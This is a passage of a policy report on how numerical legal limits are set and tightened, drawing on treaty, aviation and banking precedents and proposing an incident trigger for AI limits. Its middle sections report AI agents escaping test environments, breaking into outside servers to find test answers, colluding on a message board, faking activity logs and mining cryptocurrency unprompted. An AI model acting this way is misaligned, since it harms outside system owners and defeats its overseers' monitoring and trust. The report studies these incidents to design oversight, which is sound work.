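2. The treaty's secretariat circulates any proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it.
3. Governments try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds vote. Under an amendment agreed in 1990, the two-thirds must include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others, as UNEP, the UN's environment programme, records.
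4. The decision binds every party and normally takes effect six months after official notification, according to the provision quoted in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*.

This route applies only to chemicals the treaty already controls. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

Governments used adjustments almost at once. The table shows the limits on CFC consumption in industrial countries. Developing countries had longer to comply.

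| Agreed | In force | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| September 1987 (original treaty) | January 1989 | half of the 1986 level from mid-1998 |
| June 1990 | March 1991 | zero from 2000 |
| November 1992 | September 1993 | zero from 1996 |

The 1990 adjustment took just over eight months to come into force, according to the dates in the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The text of an adjustment can be very short. In 1995, governments tightened the cap on hydrochlorofluorocarbons, a less harmful substitute for CFCs, by replacing "three point one" with "two point eight" (UNEP, *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*). The cap equals a country's hydrochlorofluorocarbon consumption in 1989 plus that percentage of its CFC consumption in the same year. A country that had consumed 100,000 tonnes of CFCs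 in 1989 therefore lost 300 tonnes of its allowance.

The United Nations (2018) reported that the ozone layer was healing and would probably recover around the middle of the century. A 2022 scientific assessment projected recovery by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica.

The adjustment procedure was only one reason the CFC phase-out succeeded. Only a few companies made most of the world's CFCs, those companies developed substitutes, and richer countries helped poorer ones pay for the change. Governments were free to ignore the expert panels, as European ministers can ignore fisheries scientists, but cheap substitutes made the advice easier to follow.

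The ban also had exceptions. People with asthma needed inhalers that used CFCs, so for years after the ban governments authorised limited amounts for such essential uses on the advice of the technology panel.

Outsiders could also detect cheating. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues concluded from atmospheric measurements that emissions of one banned CFC had risen since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions later fell.

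### Conditions for an AI limit

Fishing councils must follow their scientists' current number, and an adjustment to the Montreal Protocol replaces an old limit for every country at once. State opioid laws stayed the same when the CDC changed its advice, as did OSHA's chemical limits when ACGIH revised its list. An AI statute would avoid this problem if it required developers to obey the latest limit recommended by an expert panel and adopted by a public agency. The agency would have to act faster than the Montreal parties, who need six months' notice before a decision and wait six months after it. In that year, the compute needed for a given performance might fall almost threefold. The law should also specify what happens if the panel loses its staff and publishes nothing.

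Exceptions to a legal limit need someone with a reason to grant them. Pharmacies and insurers could get into trouble for supplying too many opioids, but rarely for leaving a patient in pain. An AI regulator would face similar pressure, because the public would blame it for a catastrophe but seldom notice if it blocked a useful model. The inhaler exemption is a better example to follow. An outside panel reviews each request, and governments approve a fixed amount. An AI law could handle exemptions for safety research or defensive cybersecurity work the same way.

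A number that is easy to measure does not necessarily make a good legal limit. Fishing limits have worked better than opioid dose limits, even though a dose can be calculated from a conversion table and the fish in the sea can't be counted. A dose of 90 MME may be dangerous for one patient and appropriate for another, and 10^26 FLOP of training compute may produce a dangerous model or a harmless one. Atmospheric measurements also can't expose a false report of training compute.

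An AI panel could respond to weak measurements with margins like those for summer flounder. Suppose it believed that training runs became dangerous at 10^26 FLOP, but thought its estimate might be three times too high and that developers might exceed their declared compute by 20 per cent:

10^26 / (3 × 1.2) ≈ 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Developers would object to a limit that far below the estimated danger. The fisheries committee needed a margin of only 6 per cent because its scientists had observed the stock for decades, but an AI panel would have no such record.

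## How incidents make and tighten limits

Legislatures often adopt limits in response to an accident, as New York did for trainee doctors' hours after Libby Zion's death. Some propose limits and then drop them, as Georgia did after Nadya Suleman gave birth to octuplets. A law can also specify that a limit will tighten when a defined event occurs. American bank regulation works this way, but no AI law does yet.

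### The 1,500-hour rule for airline pilots

On 12 February 2009, Colgan Air Flight 3407 crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate airlines, published its findings a year later. As the plane slowed on its approach, the controls began to shake, warning the pilots that the wings were about to lose lift. The captain pulled back on the controls instead of pushing forward, and the plane stalled. The NTSB also blamed the crew for not watching their airspeed and for chatting during the descent, and the airline for poor procedures in icy weather.

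The NTSB did not list a lack of flying hours among the causes. The captain had flown 3,379 hours and the first officer 2,244. The board made more than 20 recommendations on matters such as stall training, fatigue and pilots' records, but none for a minimum number of hours.

Congress set a minimum number of flying hours anyway in August 2010, after victims' families had campaigned for stricter rules. From August 2013, first officers needed the same certificate as captains, which normally takes 1,500 hours of flying, up from about 250. Both Colgan pilots had far more than 1,500 hours, so the rule would not have kept either off the flight. It might have delayed the captain's career, because Colgan had hired him in 2005 with about 600 hours.

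The law let the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) credit academic training toward the 1,500-hour requirement. A committee of airlines, unions and educators recommended letting some graduates of structured courses qualify with about 500 hours, though not every member agreed. The FAA's 2013 rule gave less credit, setting the minimum at 750 hours for military pilots, 1,000 for graduates with a four-year aviation degree, and 1,250 for those with a two-year degree. In its analysis of the rule, the FAA could not find a measurable relationship between the 1,500-hour requirement and accidents.

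Supporters of the requirement point to the safety record. Accidents killed only two passengers on the scheduled flights of large American airlines between the Colgan crash and January 2025, when an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington, killing 67 people. But no passengers died in the first four and a half years after the Colgan crash, before the requirement took effect. The FAA also introduced new rules on fatigue and stall training during this period. European airlines, which may hire first officers with 200 to 250 hours, had a good record too.

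The most direct evidence comes from *Pilot Source Study 2015*, in which Guy Smith, Elizabeth Bjerke and colleagues examined the training results of new pilots at American regional airlines after the requirement took effect. Pilots with 1,500 hours or fewer did better than those with more. Many of the researchers worked at universities that teach flying, and success in training is only a rough guide to safety. Still, the result suggests that the quality of a pilot's hours matters more than their number.

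The requirement probably made pilots scarcer. A new pilot who logs about 70 hours a month by teaching needs roughly 18 months to get from 250 hours to 1,500. In 2014 GAO reported that 11 of the 12 regional airlines it interviewed had trouble hiring enough pilots, but it found mixed evidence of a general shortage and noted that low pay was part of the problem. Starting pay at some regional airlines was little more than $20,000 a year around the time of the crash. By 2022, several paid new first officers about $90 an hour.

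The same 2010 law also ordered measures that matched the investigators' findings much better, including stall training and a shared database of pilots' records. Airlines had until 2019 to comply with the main stall-training requirements, and the FAA did not finish the database rule until 2021. The 1,500-hour requirement took effect first because Congress had written the number and the deadline into the statute. Regional airlines have since lobbied to relax it, but Congress kept it when it renewed the FAA's powers in 2024.

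### When a law fits the accident

In *Oversight in Hindsight* (2012), regulation scholars Christopher Carrigan and Cary Coglianese argue that a disaster does not by itself prove that the rules were bad. Most laws tell regulators to balance safety against other goals, so some accidents will happen even under good rules. To find out whether a rule failed, an investigator also has to look at the many occasions when it was in force and nothing went wrong.

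*Policy Shock* (2017), edited by Edward Balleisen, Lori Bennear, Kimberly Krawiec and Jonathan Wiener, compares how the United States, Europe and Japan responded to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. Its contributors found that some crises led to new agencies or strict rules and others to little change, depending partly on which explanation of the crisis prevailed. The editors favour permanent investigating bodies like the NTSB, which can establish causes before politicians settle on a remedy.

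In contrast to the Colgan crash, the *Exxon Valdez* spill led to a rule that acted directly on the way the oil had escaped. The tanker ran aground in Alaska in 1989, tore open its single hull and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. In 1990 Congress required new tankers to have double hulls and phased out single-hulled ones over 25 years. Tsz Leung Yip, Wayne Talley and Di Jin estimated in 2011 that a double hull reduces the size of a spill from a tanker accident by 62 per cent on average.

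Even a law passed after investigators report their findings can fit the accident poorly. Congress acted on the Colgan crash six months after the investigators had reported, but chose a limit that both pilots had already met. A useful test of any such law is whether it would have changed the accident that prompted it.

### Models that reached outside systems

Legislators can apply that test to the AI incidents disclosed in the summer of 2026. In the most serious one, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with reduced safeguards and supposedly without internet access. The models escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, to look for the answers to the hacking test. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 1,200 AI agents found a message board that other agents had improvised, and 700 joined the attack.

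Nobody was hurt. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, gained full control of one, and obtained some private data and passwords, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The Indian Express' *Hugging Face confirms data breach by AI agent* reported that Hugging Face had found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets.

OpenAI was slow to recognise what had happened.

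| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents leaving messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security staff respond to an outage that the agents caused, without understanding its significance |
| 11 July | The agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is responsible |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its own models to the attack |
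| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

Citing Reuters, Herald Business' *OpenAI's AI models hacked external sites for a week before anyone noticed* reported that OpenAI learned of its models' role only after Hugging Face had contained the attack and the FBI had received a report of it. OpenAI says the monitoring system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

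The day before OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, it had described a separate case in which an unreleased model escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Anthropic then searched the records of more than 141,000 test runs. On 30 July it announced that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s models gained unauthorised ‘real-world’ access during testing*. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which had left the models connected to the internet. It later reported a fourth case, and Meta disclosed an incident of its own, according to Infosecurity Magazine. In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company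 had not disclosed.

Khaleej Times' *Has AI become too powerful?* (2026) describes two earlier incidents. In March, developers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba found one of their models trying to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. In April, Anthropic's Mythos model emailed a safety researcher at the company to say that it was browsing the internet, although its testers had tried to isolate it.

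### The response

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their own training. OpenAI also adopted an internal rule for the most severe kind of alert. Its staff should pause the activity concerned unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Politicians and employees proposed broader measures. Amodei and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. Two members of Congress unveiled a bipartisan bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission. On 4 September, the legislators who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws called on the companies to negotiate a common, third-party-verified framework for pacing AI, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Amodei's September essay on slowing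 the frontier cited the Hugging Face attack, as Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* notes. The Sanders–Casar bill followed later that month.

Some of the response became law. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that California's governor signed two bills on 9 September, one creating a framework for independent AI audits and the other a state register of auditors. Neither sets a limit on training or deployment. The state's attorney general announced an investigation into the attack. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a commentary newsletter, reports that the Federal Trade Commission is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies.

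The White House accord addressed the incidents most directly, because its first layer of controls covers models that hack into other systems. But the signatories wrote only that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls, as a former US official who negotiated binding security agreements with companies points out in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. By early December, the incidents had led to proposals containing numbers, but no binding numerical limit on training or deployment.

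That may be better than a hasty limit aimed at the wrong cause. After investigating, OpenAI blamed training that had rewarded cheating, tests that agents kept attempting but could not solve, weak isolation and missing monitors. The most active agents had also used unusually large amounts of computation on their tasks. In *Policy Shock*'s terms, several explanations are still competing. Representative Ro Khanna, for example, told Mission Local that reinforcement learning was the exact cause and that a federal institute should regulate it.

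Like the 1,500-hour rule, a cap of 10^26 FLOP on training would probably not have prevented the incident that prompted it. Judging by McCandlish's remark that the existing threshold did not cover the incident, the cap would have allowed the models involved. A cap of 10^25 might have blocked them, but also many models that never attacked anyone. OpenAI's findings more directly support a limit on how much computation an agent may spend on one test before a person reviews its work, or a ban on running such tests without monitoring.

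### What developers have to report

Before an incident can tighten a limit, officials have to hear about it. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The text in AGORA defines four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's parameters, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
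- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to undermine its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour

Only the last kind can occur without harming anyone. An analysis by the California Legislature shows that legislators narrowed some of the categories to incidents that actually cause harm.

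A deputy director of the state's emergency office told a hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. That conclusion is open to dispute, because independent investigators found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception of its own staff. Even a developer that accepted this argument would have had to decide whether the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

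| Law | What developers report | Deadline | Effect on limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | none |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | incidents defined in closely similar terms | 72 hours | none, though a new state office can write rules |
| EU AI Act | serious incidents involving models with systemic risk | "without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | none automatically |

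*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives New York's deadline, and IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* reproduces part of the law's definition. Even with its shorter deadline, New York's law would not have covered the Hugging Face attack if officials there read the definition as California's did.

The European law's definition is wider and includes serious harm to property and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The code of practice gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model. Since August 2026 the European Commission has also been able to make a developer reduce a model's risks, restrict the model or withdraw it. A report could lead the Commission to act, but numerical limits change only if officials decide to change them. It is less clear how the reporting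 duty applies to a model that its developer uses only internally and never offers in Europe.

In California, the emergency office reviews the reports and may pass them to legislators or other agencies. From January 2027 it must also publish an anonymised summary every year. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy and says California will need to make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents. OpenAI has asked the state to require monitoring of models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another company's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Either change would give officials more information without changing any limits.

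### Prompt corrective action in banking

In the 1980s, American supervisors let many insolvent savings institutions stay open in the hope that they would recover, and the losses eventually cost taxpayers more than $100 billion. Congress responded in 1991 with prompt corrective action, which requires regulators to take certain steps when a bank's capital falls below set levels.

The table uses the leverage ratio. The example bank starts with $1 billion of assets and $50 million of capital, a ratio of 5 per cent. Each loss reduces both. After a loss of $12 million, for instance:

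(50 − 12) / (1,000 − 12) = 38 / 988 ≈ 3.8 per cent

| Category | Ratio | Example bank's total loss | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5% or more | none | no restrictions |
| Adequately capitalised | 4% to under 5% | $6 million (4.4%) | needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | under 4% | $12 million (3.8%) | must file a recovery plan, normally within 45 days; limits on growth and dividends |
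| Significantly undercapitalised | under 3% | $22 million (2.9%) | regulators must also take a stronger step, such as forcing a sale of shares or replacing managers |
| Critically undercapitalised | 2% or less | $32 million (1.9%) | regulators must normally take over the bank within 90 days |

Banks must also meet risk-weighted requirements, and the lowest category uses a slightly different measure of capital. At the 90-day deadline, regulators can choose another course only if they document why it would work better. This leaves them some judgement but makes inaction harder to defend.

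Banks seem to have responded to the levels before reaching them. Raj Aggarwal and Kevin Jacques found in 2001 that banks raised their capital ratios after the law passed, without taking more credit risk to compensate.

The system performed poorly in the financial crisis of 2008. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) found that the deposit insurance fund lost money on every bank that failed after going through prompt corrective action for low capital. These losses were about as large, relative to the banks' assets, as those at failed banks that had not gone through the process. The main reason was that capital falls late, because a bank records the loss on a bad loan only after the borrower stops paying. Examiners had usually noticed problems well before capital fell but did not consistently act on them. GAO recommended that regulators consider adding an earlier trigger based on other warning signs.

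A bank can fail too quickly for its capital level to trigger intervention. Silicon Valley Bank still counted as well capitalised when customers withdrew $42 billion in one day in March 2023, and regulators closed it the next day. An AI trigger tied to deaths or billions of dollars in damage would have the same weakness, because those outcomes appear late. Unauthorised entry into another company's computers is an earlier sign.

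### Stock-market circuit breakers

After American share prices fell by more than a fifth on 19 October 1987, stock exchanges introduced circuit breakers, which stop all trading within seconds when the market falls by a set amount. Now a fall of 7 per cent in the S&P 500 share index stops trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13 per cent stops it for another 15, and a fall of 20 per cent closes the market for the day. The 15-minute halts don't apply near the end of the day.

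Nobody has to certify the event, because everyone can see the index. The halt also ends automatically, so no official has to take the blame for lifting it.

But a known trigger can make people rush to act before it is reached. If traders expect a halt, they may sell early to avoid being stuck with their shares, and the selling brings the halt closer. Economists call this the magnet effect. In January 2016, China introduced circuit breakers that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, the second time after less than half an hour, including the halt. Regulators then suspended the system. The narrow gap between the two levels probably encouraged the rush, though Chinese shares were already falling for other reasons.

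Studies of the magnet effect disagree. David Cho and colleagues (2003) found that prices in Taiwan, which had daily limits on price changes, accelerated towards the upper limit, but they found only weak evidence of acceleration towards the lower one. In the United States, the 7 per cent halt took effect four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded the following year that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm, though some of its members run the system it was judging.

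AI developers would have more time than traders do to act before a limit tightens. A company that expected a tighter limit could start a large training run early, or begin using a new model before a longer waiting period applied. A trigger could discourage this by covering runs already under way and models already in use.

### A worked incident trigger

If Congress adopted the 60-day version of Amodei's proposed waiting period, the law could add an incident trigger along these lines. The figures are illustrative.

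| Part of the rule | Provision |
|---|---|
| Qualifying event, level 1 | a developer's model enters a computer system outside the company without the owner's permission |
| Qualifying event, level 2 | the model gains administrator-level control of such a system |
| Immediate duty | the developer stops the runs involved within 24 hours of learning of the event and reports it within 72 hours |
| Certification | an independent board with power to demand records decides within 14 days of the report whether the event happened and at which level |
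| What tightens | the waiting period rises to 90 days (level 1) or 120 days (level 2), including for models already waiting |
| Who is covered | the developer concerned, or every frontier developer if the board certifies events at two companies within 90 days |
| End | after 180 days, if outside testers confirm that the developer has fixed the weakness; otherwise the board may extend it by 90 days at a time, with published reasons |

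The board would certify facts and leave blame for later. The NTSB took almost a year to explain the Colgan crash. That is too long to wait before tightening a limit, but it is a reasonable time to take before passing a permanent law. The temporary limit would give investigators that time. They would also need legal powers. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research access to only 18 days of activity, and the two groups agreed not to examine how well the company had responded.

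The rule tightens a waiting period because doing so does not require anyone to work out how many FLOP are dangerous. Its cost would be moderate. By the earlier formula, if a new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, a 60-day wait delays the next generation by 20 days:

60 × (1 − 1/1.5) = 20 days

120 × (1 − 1/1.5) = 40 days

A level 2 event would therefore add about 20 days to the developer's delay per generation. If the new model tripled the speed of research, the extra delay would be 40 days.

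The Hugging Face attack would have been a level 2 event. OpenAI identified its models' role on 20 July, so its report would have been due by 23 July and the board's decision by 6 August. If Anthropic had reported its incidents on 30 July, the board would have had to rule on them by 13 August. The longer wait would then have applied to every frontier developer, including those that had reported nothing, more than six weeks before six companies signed the accord.

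It would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which took place nine days before OpenAI knew its models were involved. If OpenAI had recognised and reported the German website incident in May, it would have had to stop the runs involved about six weeks before the attack. That might have made a difference, but it is uncertain whether those runs had anything to do with the attack.

### Under-reporting

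A trigger gives companies a reason to hide incidents. Suppose tightening would cost a developer C, outsiders would discover a hidden incident with probability q, and the penalty for hiding it is F. Reporting costs C, while hiding costs q × (C + F) on average. Reporting is therefore cheaper only if:

F > C × (1 − q) / q

If tightening a limit costs $200 million and outsiders discover 30 per cent of hidden incidents, the penalty for hiding one has to exceed about $467 million to deter it. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million. Large fines would help, and so would whistleblowers and victims, who make discovery more likely.

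Aviation also rewards reporting. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to send confidential reports of their mistakes to a system run by NASA. The FAA generally waives penalties for a pilot who unintentionally broke a rule and reported it within ten days, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. An AI law could tighten limits by one level less for a developer that finds and reports its own incident promptly.

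Penalties do nothing about incidents that a company has not noticed. OpenAI's leaders seem to have missed the significance of the early signs, and Anthropic found its cases only by searching old records. A trigger could make companies reluctant to search, since each discovery might slow them down. The law would therefore have to require companies to monitor for incidents, search for them regularly, and report whatever they find.

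### False alarms

Real incidents are rare, so even an accurate monitor will mostly raise false alarms. If a monitor had checked all of Anthropic's 141,000 test runs and wrongly flagged one in every 1,000, it would have raised about 141 false alarms, while Claude had actually entered the systems of three outside organisations. If every alarm lengthened the waiting period, companies would spend most of the year under tighter limits for no reason, and legislators would probably repeal the rule.

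The illustrative rule requires stronger evidence for the more disruptive response. A developer can stop a single run after an alarm and restart it a few hours later, as OpenAI's 30-minute rule allows. The waiting period changes only after the board confirms that a model entered someone else's system, which the victim's records can often establish.

The definition also leaves out bad behaviour inside a sealed test. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told AFP that developers need to test models with weaker safeguards to learn what future ones will be able to do. A rule that counted every attempted escape would punish the companies that test most thoroughly.

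### Harms too large to wait for

An incident trigger can only act after an incident. It works best where many small failures occur for every disaster, because the small ones give warning. Suppose AI models would otherwise cause 100 incidents over some period, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of being a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63 per cent

If the trigger worked perfectly, so that no incident followed the first, the chance of a catastrophe would fall to 1 per cent. But if half of all incidents were catastrophes, the chance would still be 50 per cent, because the trigger acts only after the first incident.

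Limits meant to prevent break-ins during testing can probably be tightened after an incident. At least four companies, counting Alibaba, found models reaching beyond their test environments in 2026, and none reported any deaths. Waiting for an incident may be too late for a biological weapon built with a model's help, since the first one released could start an epidemic that no later limit would undo. Theft of a dangerous model's parameters is also hard to reverse, because the thief can keep copies. For these dangers, the limit has to be tight before anything happens, and regulators can use capability tests such as those in Karnofsky's if-then commitments to decide when it applies.
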